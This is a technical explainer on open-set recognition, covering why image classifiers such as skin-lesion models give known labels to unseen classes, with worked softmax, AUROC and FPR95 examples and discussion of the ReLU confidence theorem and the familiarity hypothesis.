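# Open-Set Recognition: Why Neural Networks Mistake Novel Classes for Known Ones

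## What open-set recognition asks of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list in advance and train the program on labelled examples of every class. Researchers usually then test it on new pictures of the same classes, an arrangement they call the closed set. In use, the classifier also receives pictures of other things. Open-set recognition (OSR) is the task of correctly labelling inputs from the listed classes while rejecting inputs from any other class. Most experiments in the field use images, as do all those in this section.

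Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, describe a typical case in which a classifier trained on five types of skin cancer is shown a sixth and labels it as one of the five. In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public competition that tested a similar problem on a large scale. It supplied 25,331 training images covering eight diagnoses, including melanoma, common moles and basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer). ISIC (2019) told entrants that the test set would also contain a class absent from the training data, which their systems had to identify. That class made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. It consisted mainly of scars and harmless inflammations such as eczema and psoriasis.

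The entrants knew that the test would include images from outside the eight diagnoses, but their algorithms still handled them badly. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) found that the 25 best algorithms recognised an average of 11% of these extra images as belonging to none of the eight, no better than guessing among nine options. The algorithms labelled 47.1% of the extra images as cancers: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Basal cell carcinoma was probably the most common of these labels because such cancers are pink, as were most of the extra lesions. Dermatologists also found the extra images hard, but in a direct comparison they classified 26% correctly, compared with 6% for the algorithms.

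### From image to label

Suppose that a photograph of eczema goes into a network trained on only three diagnoses: melanoma, mole and basal cell carcinoma. (Three keeps the arithmetic short, and the numbers are invented.) The network's layers turn the pixels into a vector of activations in the last hidden layer, the features, written $F(x)$ for an input $x$. For each class $c$ the network has a vector of weights $W_c$ and usually a constant $b_c$, both learned in training. From these it computes a raw score for the class, the logit:

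$$l_c(x) = W_c \cdot F(x) + b_c$$

A logit can be any real number. Let the three logits for the eczema photograph be 1.0 for melanoma, 0.5 for mole and 3.0 for basal cell carcinoma. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{l_k(x)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the known classes. The exponentials are about 2.72, 1.65 and 20.09, so the softmax values are 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82. The classifier returns the class with the largest value, so it labels the eczema as basal cell carcinoma with a score of 0.82.

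The weights that produced this answer come from minimising a loss. The standard one is cross-entropy, which for a training image $x$ with correct class $c$ equals

$$J(x) = -\log S_c(x)$$

If the photograph had shown a basal cell carcinoma, its loss would be $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If it had shown a mole, the loss would be about 2.70, and training would push the mole logit up and the others down. Training repeats such adjustments to lower the average loss over the training images, all of which belong to known classes. For the eczema photograph, the loss is undefined because none of the three labels is correct. Softmax also cannot return "none of the known classes", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, because its values must sum to 1 over the known classes, which here are the three diagnoses.

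### The task stated formally

OSR adds that missing answer. In the notation of Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of known classes, those with labelled training examples, and $\mathcal{U}$ is a set of unknown classes, which have none. Training uses pairs of an input and a label from $\mathcal{C}$. A closed-set test draws its labels from $\mathcal{C}$ again, while an open-set test draws them from $\mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{U}$. For every test input the system has to produce a probability for each known class and also a detection score $s(x)$, which should be high when the input belongs to any class in $\mathcal{C}$ and low when it does not. A threshold $\theta$ turns the score into a decision:

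- if $s(x) \geq \theta$, accept the input and return the most probable class in $\mathcal{C}$;
- if $s(x) < \theta$, return "unknown".

The simplest detection score is the largest softmax value. With it, a threshold of 0.9 would reject the eczema photograph, while a threshold of 0.8 would accept it as cancer. A higher threshold also rejects every genuine melanoma whose largest softmax value falls below it. Like a closed-set classifier, an open-set system can confuse two known classes, but it can also accept an unknown input or reject a known one. It does not have to name the unknown class or sort the rejected inputs into groups.

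Nobody can list all the members of $\mathcal{U}$. Dhamija and colleagues treat the set of all possible labels as infinite, which makes $\mathcal{U}$ infinite too, because $\mathcal{C}$ is finite. Experiments can only sample $\mathcal{U}$, and researchers usually do this by holding some labeled classes out of training and including them in the test.

Much work skips even this. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a classifier built for the eight diagnoses of the 2019 competition. Its developers dropped the images of the extra class and tested on the remaining 6,191. Accuracy on those images is a legitimate measure, but it doesn't show what the classifier does with a condition outside the eight, such as eczema.

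### Open space risk

*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that neural networks' overconfident errors on unfamiliar data had been documented for decades before open-set recognition was formally defined. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) defined it in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They worked with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that in its basic form separates two classes with a flat boundary. It labels everything on one side "dog", say, and everything on the other side "not dog". Even if the boundary separates the training images perfectly, the dog side extends without limit. The classifier therefore labels a raccoon "dog" if its measurements land on that side, however far they are from those of any dog in the training set.

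The space far from all known data is what Scheirer and colleagues call open space. Their argument is that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label there, so each region of open space that it labels as known adds risk. Take one class of interest, and let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier recognises that class and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball containing all the positive training examples together with the open space $\mathcal{O}$ that the classifier labels positive. Open space risk is then

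$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Open space risk is the share of the positively labelled volume that lies far from the data. Suppose the boundary is flat, the training data lie in a ball of radius $r_y$, and open space is everything between that ball and a larger one of radius $r_o$. The risk is then roughly $1 - (r_y/r_o)^d$ in $d$ dimensions. If the outer radius is ten times the inner one, the risk is 0.99 in two dimensions and even closer to 1 in the hundreds of dimensions that feature vectors usually have.

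A classifier could make this risk tiny by accepting only a small neighbourhood of its training images, and it would then reject most new pictures of dogs. The definition of OSR therefore balances two quantities. The goal is a function $f$ that minimises

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$$

where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$, the empirical risk, measures errors on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. The method that Scheirer and colleagues proposed, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. They put the slab's risk at zero in the limit, because it fills a vanishing share of the ball as the ball grows. That divides by the volume of the whole ball. Under the ratio defined above, which divides by the labelled volume, the slab does no better than the half-space, since it too runs on without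 end between its two planes.

The formula is better read as a statement of the aim than as something to compute. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call it a qualitative description, and its originators acknowledged that other definitions might be more precise. The formula counts volume even where no real input would fall, and it covers only one class at a time. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) extends it to multiple classes by dividing the space outside each known class into the part that other known classes occupy and the infinite remainder, where the unknown classes are. The idea still influenced later methods such as OpenMax, which lowers a known class's probability as an input's features move away from that class's average.

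A larger gap concerns unknown classes that lie close to the training data. Bahavan and colleagues regard these as the main difficulty of OSR, because inputs from unknown classes often land very close to known ones in feature space. Near unknowns are unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones, as a pink patch of eczema resembles a basal cell carcinoma. Far unknowns, such as a photograph of a car sent to the skin classifier, do not resemble them. A classifier that accepted only inputs very close to its training data would reject the car but could still accept the eczema.

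Results depend heavily on how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. To test classifiers trained on 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Vaze and colleagues assembled two sets of 1,000 new categories each. The categories in the "Hard" set were closer in meaning to the training categories than those in the "Easy" set. They report that switching between these sets changes performance much more than changing "openness", a measure from the 2013 paper that depends only on the numbers of classes.

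### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Developers can train a classifier with pictures of things outside its list of classes as negative examples. Researchers call the classes in these pictures "known unknowns" and those absent from training "unknown unknowns", terms that come from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Dhamija and colleagues divide the unknown classes $\mathcal{U}$ into a small subset $\mathcal{B}$, from which training samples exist, and everything else. In one of their experiments, handwritten digits were the known classes, Latin letters were the known unknowns, and Devanagari characters, which appeared only in testing, were the unknown unknowns.

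A classifier that recognizes known unknowns may still fail on unknown unknowns. *LORD* (2023) notes that known unknowns at test time resemble the negatives used in training, which makes them easier to identify, while unknown unknowns can lie anywhere in feature space. In the skin-lesion competition, the winning team gathered its own pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin and trained a model on them to catch the extra class. Yet the top algorithm identified only 1.6% of that class correctly, according to Combalia and colleagues. Usage of the terms varies. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* applies "known unknowns" to any unfamiliar input on which a model's confidence is low, whether or not training included negatives. The plain term "unknown class" normally means an unknown unknown.

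### Neighbouring tasks

Several other research fields also build systems that flag unusual inputs, and their names often stand in for one another.

Strictly defined, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags any input that comes from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not its class is new. For example, an OOD detector may rightly flag a melanoma photographed with a different imaging technique, whereas an OSR system should still call it melanoma. Bahavan and colleagues distinguish the two fields this way. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that most work called OOD detection also aims to detect new classes, so for classification the two fields tackle the same problem but test it differently. OSR researchers typically split one dataset into known and unknown classes. OOD researchers train on one dataset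 and test with inputs from another. For instance, they may train on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and test with pictures of house numbers. The second dataset usually differs in more than its classes, so a detector can succeed by picking up a change in image style.

Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group. A camera system above an assembly line, for example, has to detect damaged parts but doesn't have to sort the undamaged ones by type. The training data may also be less clean. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes anomaly detection as learning from unfiltered data that may already contain a few defective items.

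Classification with a reject option is older than OSR and easy to confuse with it, since both can refuse to classify an input. As Geng and colleagues stress, every input in this setting belongs to a known class, and the system abstains when the choice between classes is too uncertain. It should abstain on a lesion that looks halfway between a mole and a melanoma, with softmax values of 0.48 and 0.47. But it would accept the eczema photograph, which scores 0.82 for a single class.

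### AUROC and FPR95 on six images

An example with six test images shows how researchers grade a detection score. Three images come from known classes and three from unknown ones, and all six are ranked by their largest softmax value.

| Image | Class | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | known | 0.95 |
| Mole | known | 0.90 |
| Eczema | unknown | 0.82 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | known | 0.60 |
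| Scar | unknown | 0.45 |
| Wart | unknown | 0.40 |

AUROC is the probability that a random known input gets a higher detection score than a random unknown one, with ties counting half. Computing it doesn't require choosing a single threshold. Three known and three unknown images make nine pairs. The melanoma and the mole each outscore all three unknowns, and the basal cell carcinoma outscores two, so the known image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs. This gives an AUROC of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it equals the probability defined above.

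FPR95 (FPR stands for "false positive rate") is the share of unknown inputs accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known inputs. For the 6,191 competition images of known diseases, the threshold would have to accept about 5,880. With only three known images, it has to accept all three to reach 95%, so it drops to 0.60. The classifier then accepts the eczema as known and rejects the scar and the wart, so FPR95 is one third.

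The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the score of the basal cell carcinoma fell from 0.60 to 0.35, AUROC would drop from 0.89 to 0.67, but FPR95 would jump to 100%, because a threshold low enough to accept that image accepts every image. Both measures count an accepted image from a known class as a success, whatever label it receives. If the network had labeled the melanoma a mole, with the same score of 0.95, neither measure would change. OSR studies therefore also report closed-set accuracy, the share of test inputs from known classes that get the right label.

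## Why an unseen class receives a known label, sometimes with high confidence

In the worked example above, the classifier labeled a photograph of eczema as basal cell carcinoma with a softmax value of 0.82. It returned a known label because it must choose one of the three diagnoses on its list. That constraint doesn't explain the high value, since the network could have assigned about a third to each diagnosis and still returned the one with the slightly higher value.

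### Every input falls in some class's region

Ties aside, the classifier assigns every feature vector to the class with the largest logit, so the known classes' regions cover the whole feature space. The region for basal cell carcinoma contains every feature vector for which that class has a higher logit than the other two. Flat boundaries separate it from the other classes' regions, and it can extend without limit in other directions, like the "dog" side of a support vector machine.

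Softmax discards some of the evidence that might have warned a user. Its values sum to 1 over the $K$ known classes, so the largest is always at least $1/K$. They also depend only on the differences between logits, so an image that matches every diagnosis poorly gets the same values as one that matches a single diagnosis well if those differences are the same. The eczema photograph, for example, had logits of 1.0, 0.5 and 3.0, which give softmax values of 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82. Subtracting 10 from each logit makes all three strongly negative but leaves the softmax values unchanged.

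In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) describe a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories that labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball" and a fish from an unknown category "hammerhead". They found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs received softmax values low enough for a threshold to reject them. Thresholding helped, but they judged it a weak tool.

### Confidence far from the training data

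The best-known theoretical account of high confidence comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network amounts to a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

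$$l(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $V$ has one row per class. The boundaries where units switch divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Such functions are called piecewise affine.

The simplest case is a ReLU network without biases, the constants that each layer adds. Multiplying its input by a positive number doesn't turn any unit on or off, so it multiplies every logit by the same number. If an input gives logits of (2, 0, 0), the softmax value of the first class is $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 0.79. Tripling the input changes the logits to (6, 0, 0) and raises that value to 0.995. At ten times the original input, the value is within a hundred-millionth of 1.

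With biases, units can switch as the input grows, but they eventually stop. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, a ray from the origin must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate pulls away from the others. Biases can delay this and change which class wins. For example, suppose the first of two classes has a logit that exceeds the second's by $0.2\alpha - 4$ when the input is multiplied by $\alpha$. The second class has the higher logit until $\alpha$ reaches 20, but at $\alpha = 60$ the first leads by 8 and has a softmax value of 0.9997.

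The theorem states that for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{l_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{l_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

provided that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. It does fail where all the relevant units have switched off, because the logits are then constant. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, came across a similar exception with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. They trained 15 small networks to reproduce the curve $x^2$ on a short interval. Outside it, 14 grew without bound in both directions, while one levelled off on one side because all its input weights had the same sign.

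Dividing all the logits by a constant after training, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because scaling the input further makes the confidence high again. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that other measures of uncertainty also settle at fixed values far from the data, even when they combine several ReLU networks.

How far is far? Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied them until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. In most cases the results were no longer valid images, because some of their pixel values exceeded the maximum. But after clipping the values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. (At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves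 about 88% of the values at the maximum, so these were nearly white images with specks.)

The theorem itself does not apply to images, because their pixel values are bounded. It fits better when an input can grow without limit, as time can in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), where the predictions reach their limiting distribution only a few years past the observed data.

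### Remedies for far-away inputs

Some architectures avoid high confidence on inputs far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit's output fades as the input moves away from a stored training point. Hein and colleagues prove that far from all of these points, the logits become nearly equal and each of the $K$ known classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. The network still returns a known label, but its confidence is low enough for a threshold to reject the input.

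Many current networks use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in the theoretical limit of infinite width, a single such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. This prevents the logits from growing indefinitely, but bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With three classes, a logit 10 higher than the other two gives a softmax probability of about 0.9999.

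Another approach is to add a class for everything else. An ordinary "none" class has the same kind of logit as the others, so the theorem treats it as one more candidate, and some known class may still outgrow it. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gave the extra class a logit that grows faster:

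$$l_{K+1}(x) = w \cdot F(x)^2 + b$$

The square applies to each feature separately, and every weight in $w$ is positive. When the features grow in proportion to the input, so do the known logits, while the extra logit grows with the square of the input.

In the earlier network with logits (2, 0, 0), the 2 could come from a single feature with value 2. An extra class with a weight of 0.1 on the squared feature and a bias of −3 then has a logit of −2.6, so it hardly affects the result. Tripling the input raises the extra class's logit to 0.6 and the first class's to 6, so the first class still wins with a softmax value of 0.99. At ten times the original input, the extra class has a logit of 37 against 20 and takes nearly all the probability. Rashid and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks the extra class wins in the limit for almost every input. The proof does not establish how far away that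 happens, and in this example tripling the input is not far enough.

The extra class was trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images and tested on random noise multiplied by 10,000. Standard networks trained on five image datasets had an FPR95 between 99.4% and 100%, meaning they accepted practically all of the noise as known. With the extra class, the FPR95 was 0% on all five. Networks with an ordinary "none" class, trained on the same miscellaneous images, had an FPR95 between 0% and 80%.

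On valid images, the squared logit made little difference. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 averaged 51.1% with standard training, 5.7% with an ordinary "none" class and 6.0% with the squared-logit version. Most of this gain evidently came from the extra training images that both "none"-class methods use.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a tendency in the opposite direction. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of their networks moved towards one fixed answer. This was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the output that minimises the average training loss when the network has to ignore its input:

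$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $y_i$ is the correct answer for training example $i$. With cross-entropy, the solution gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. If half the training images showed moles, 30% basal cell carcinomas and 20% melanomas, the solution would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every picture. The label would always be "mole", with a confidence of only 0.5.

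Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested each on altered or unfamiliar data.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same kinds of photograph with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches |
| OfficeHome product images | Clip art, artworks and ordinary photographs |
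| BREEDS living-17, classes of living things | The same classes with new subclasses |
| BREEDS non-living-26, classes of objects | The same classes with new subclasses |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin-lesion images | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon product reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users |

A simple classifier, trained to tell a test set apart from the training data, measured how unusual that test set was. The more easily it separated the two, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant solution. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers and for three losses. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest, because keeping only misclassified reviews probably also selects reviews the network was unsure about.

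One proposed explanation starts with the size of the features, which shrinks for unusual inputs. During training, each layer's weights come to respond to the limited set of directions along which training inputs vary. Unusual inputs produce activations that lie partly outside those directions, so the next layer passes on less of them, and the signal weakens further from layer to layer. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the signals in the later layers shrank as the digits were rotated further or more noise was added to the photographs.

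This reverses the effect of scaling up the input. Halving the logits (2, 0, 0) lowers the confidence from 0.79 to 0.58, and shrinking them to a tenth of their size lowers it to 0.38, close to an even split. In a network with biases, only the biases' contribution remains when the features vanish. Kang and colleagues calculated their networks' output with the activations at a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the constant solution.

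They also found exceptions. The features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant solution when they altered MNIST digits to mislead the network, and when they added impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) to the photographs of faces. The network trained to estimate age from those photographs predicted higher ages as the noise increased. They suspect that it treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

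This evidence bears only indirectly on open-set recognition, because nearly all the shifted images still belonged to known classes, such as sketches of dogs, and the BREEDS tests added new subclasses only within known classes. Hein and colleagues measured confidence on new classes, and their figures suggest that the drift is often incomplete. Their standard MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on clothing and 0.49 on grey photographs. That order fits the expected pattern, but even 0.49 is far above the 0.1 that an even split across ten classes would give. The CIFAR-10 network fits the pattern less well. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on its own test images, but it was lower on the related photographs of CIFAR-100 (0.76) than on house numbers (0.80) or blurred noise (0.83).

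Even if a standard classifier's output drifted all the way to its constant answer, the classifier would not reject the input, because that answer is still a distribution over known classes. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a different network on CIFAR-10 to predict rewards: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over ten equally common classes, any fixed label earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so the best constant answer is to abstain. As they added noise to the test images, this network abstained more often, while a standard classifier given the same choice almost never abstained.

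### How both results can hold

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by expecting outputs to diverge when they are unbounded and the network has no normalisation, and to converge to a constant when softmax or normalisation limits them. This helps with networks that predict quantities, but it doesn't settle the question for classifiers, because the theorem is about softmax confidence, and logits can grow without limit while the softmax values stay between 0 and 1.

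Another part of the explanation is that "far" from the data means different things in the theorem and in image tests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that the theorem magnifies an input, whereas the tests normally use unfamiliar pictures whose pixel values stay in the usual range. Magnification strengthens a pattern without changing it, so a handwritten 7 with ten times the brightness is still a 7, and it is debatable whether a classifier should reject it. A picture of a shirt has ordinary brightness but lacks most of the strokes that a digit network responds to, so its features tend to be smaller or to occur in unusual combinations. The theory in Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1, which rules out unlimited magnification.

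The length of the feature vector connects the two cases. If $\theta_c$ is the angle between the features and the weights of class $c$, the logit without its bias is

$$W_c \cdot F(x) = \lVert W_c \rVert \, \lVert F(x) \rVert \cos\theta_c$$

Longer feature vectors widen the gaps between logits, which raises confidence. Longer weight vectors have the same effect, which is one way confidence can rise during training.

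Pearce and colleagues tested a network trained on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. They fed it about 100 million random patterns and picked out the ones it assigned to each class with the highest confidence. All of these contained features reminiscent of the digits, which agrees with the familiarity hypothesis, the idea that detecting novel classes depends on whether familiar features are present.

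Keeping pixels in range doesn't guarantee low confidence, however. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and searched nearby for valid images that maximised confidence. On all four of their datasets, standard networks had a mean confidence of 1.00 on the resulting images, which looked nothing like the training data. Natural inputs are seldom chosen this way, so this matters mainly when someone tries to deceive the classifier.

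### Unknown classes that share known features

Neither result covers a near unknown. A photograph of eczema that resembles a basal cell carcinoma has normal brightness, so the scaling theorem doesn't apply. It also has the colour and texture that the network associates with that cancer, so there is no reason to expect its features to shrink. Bendale and Boult describe the same difficulty with sharks, where a species outside the training set can activate the network in much the same way as a known one.

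Pearce and colleagues estimated how much shared features contribute to failures on standard tests. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unknowns. A detection score based on the softmax values reached an average AUROC of 0.884, while a score that measures how densely training examples surround an input in feature space reached 0.926. The density score can reject an input that lies far from all the training features, even if softmax gives it high confidence.

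They attribute that gain of 4.2 points to two weaknesses of softmax, its high confidence outside the training clusters and its low confidence on ambiguous images of known classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points needed for a perfect score to unknown inputs whose features overlap with those of known ones. The 7.4 points may be somewhat too high an estimate, since it includes any error in the density estimate. On the other hand, the unknowns came from unrelated datasets, and overlap is probably more common when unknown classes closely resemble the known ones.

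In the extreme case, the eczema and a basal cell carcinoma have identical feature vectors. Their logits, softmax values and any other detection scores computed from those features are then identical too, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. To separate them, the network would need a feature that differs between the two, and training on melanomas, moles and basal cell carcinomas may never have required one.

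## Which features a classifier learns and which it discards

Consider a network trained to label photographs as cats or dogs. Whether it can later reject a fox or an aeroplane depends on what its features register, and cross-entropy shapes those features only through the two labels. For a training image $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_F J(x) = \sum_k \big(S_k(x) - y_k\big)\, W_k$$

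where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. Training moves the features against this gradient. For a photograph of a cat it reduces to $S_{\text{dog}}(x)\,(W_{\text{dog}} - W_{\text{cat}})$, so a feature gets a push only if its weights for the two classes differ. Cats and dogs both have fur, so a fur detector does nothing to separate them. A wing detector would stay at zero on every training image, and the loss would be the same with or without it.

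The finished network may still contain such features by accident, though training does nothing to preserve them. Some remain from the random starting weights, and detectors for edges and colours respond to aeroplanes as well as to cats.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this in *Domain Feature Collapse*. If training keeps only the minimum information needed to predict the labels, a network trained only on X-rays retains nothing about what all X-rays have in common, because knowing that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help with the diagnosis. Real training discards less, but they still report an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits for networks trained on medical images.

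Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured the compression in networks with 2,048 features. On six of eight specialised datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples, the features varied along only about as many directions as there were classes. Training had weakened the signal outside the main directions but had not erased it. In 38 of 40 tests, unknown images still had larger average activity there than known images did.

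### The familiarity hypothesis

One way to reject unknowns is to threshold the largest logit, the detection score that Vaze and colleagues proposed. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, suggest that this works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of novel ones. Their reasoning starts from the logit written out feature by feature:

$$l_c(x) = \sum_j W_{c,j}\, F_j(x) + b_c$$

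Suppose the cat-or-dog network has three features. For the dog class, a long muzzle has a weight of 2, a lolling tongue 2 and slit pupils −1. The cat weights are the same numbers with opposite signs, and the biases are zero. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Image | Long muzzle | Lolling tongue | Slit pupils | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Fox | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Aeroplane, pointed nose in view | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
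| Aeroplane, nose hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 5 accepts the dog and rejects the other three. The sum has no term for wings, so they don't affect the score. The fox scores low mostly because its tongue isn't showing. One aeroplane scores higher than the fox because the aeroplane's nose triggers the muzzle detector.

Dietterich and Guyer compare this limitation to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The animals later barely responded to lines in the direction they had never seen.

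### Shorter feature vectors

If unknown objects activate fewer features, their feature vectors should be shorter. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length, or norm, of its feature vectors over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Known and unknown classes had similar norms at first, but the known classes had much larger norms by the end of training, when closed-set accuracy had reached 94.6% and AUROC 0.877. The norm also worked well as a detection score by itself.

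Cross-entropy can explain why images of known classes tend to have longer feature vectors than images of unknown classes. Once the network labels a training image correctly, lengthening its feature vector lowers the loss further, so training encourages longer vectors. Images of unknown classes aren't in the training set, so training doesn't directly lengthen their vectors. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar explanation.

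To see where the shorter norms come from, Dietterich and Guyer counted active features in another network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of known classes had about 10 features with activations above 1, while images of the four unknown classes had about 6. Images of unknown classes activated fewer features at every threshold except the very lowest.

Larger networks do not all give unknown images smaller norms than known ones. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports that the developers of PostMax, a detection score, found larger norms for unknown images on large-scale data. Müller and Hein argue in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) that the evidence for smaller norms came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues see no consistent pattern in either direction, and point out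 that some known classes have smaller norms than the unknowns in Vaze and colleagues' own plots.

The conflict is stronger evidence against the norm as a general signal than against the hypothesis, because the norm includes every feature and the hypothesis is about the features that matter to a particular class. An unknown image's feature vector could have a large norm mostly because of activations that the predicted class hardly uses.

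### Blurring the object

A more direct test is to examine how each feature contributes to the logit. Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators had outlined the objects, along with matching images from ImageNet. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, trains and bicycles, and held out seven, including cats, buses and motorbikes.

The first step was to find which features respond to the object and which to the background. Each image was copied with the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged. If $F_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the original and $F_j(\tilde{x})$ its activation on the copy, the difference $F_j(x) - F_j(\tilde{x})$ shows how much the feature depends on the object. This difference was averaged over the images of each class. An average above 0.02 marked a presence feature, which is more active when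 the object is visible, and one below −0.02 marked an absence feature, which is more active when the object is blurred. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight for the class, which gives four types.

| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight | Effect of blurring on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Lowers it |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Lowers it |
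| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Raises it |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Raises it |

If the hypothesis is right, an unknown object should act much like a blurred one, and positive presence and negative absence features should account for most of the drop in the logit. The clearest case was image 838, which had the smallest maximum logit of the 857 unknown images. Compared with the average for known images of the predicted class, positive presence features lowered its logit by 6.232, negative absence features by 1.114, negative presence features by 0.130, and positive absence features by 0.050. The first two types made up about 98% of the combined drop from all four.

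Image 838 was the extreme case, but positive presence features also explained nearly all the variation across the 857 images. At the other end of the ranking, these features had the opposite effect, because some unknown objects activated familiar features more strongly than the average known object did. Part of the result is arithmetic, since a large positive logit must come mostly from positive contributions and has to lose them to fall. The experiment also showed that the missing contributions come from features that respond to the object itself, and that features counting against the predicted class hardly matter.

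The blurring method also has a blind spot. It leaves the object's outline intact, so it can miss features that respond only to shape.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer predicted from the hypothesis that hiding a known object should make it look unknown. On the PASCAL images, the largest logit separated known from unknown objects with an AUROC of only 0.67. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance. The same reasoning implies that a photograph of a dog beside an unknown animal should pass as known, because the dog activates all the familiar features, but they did not test this.

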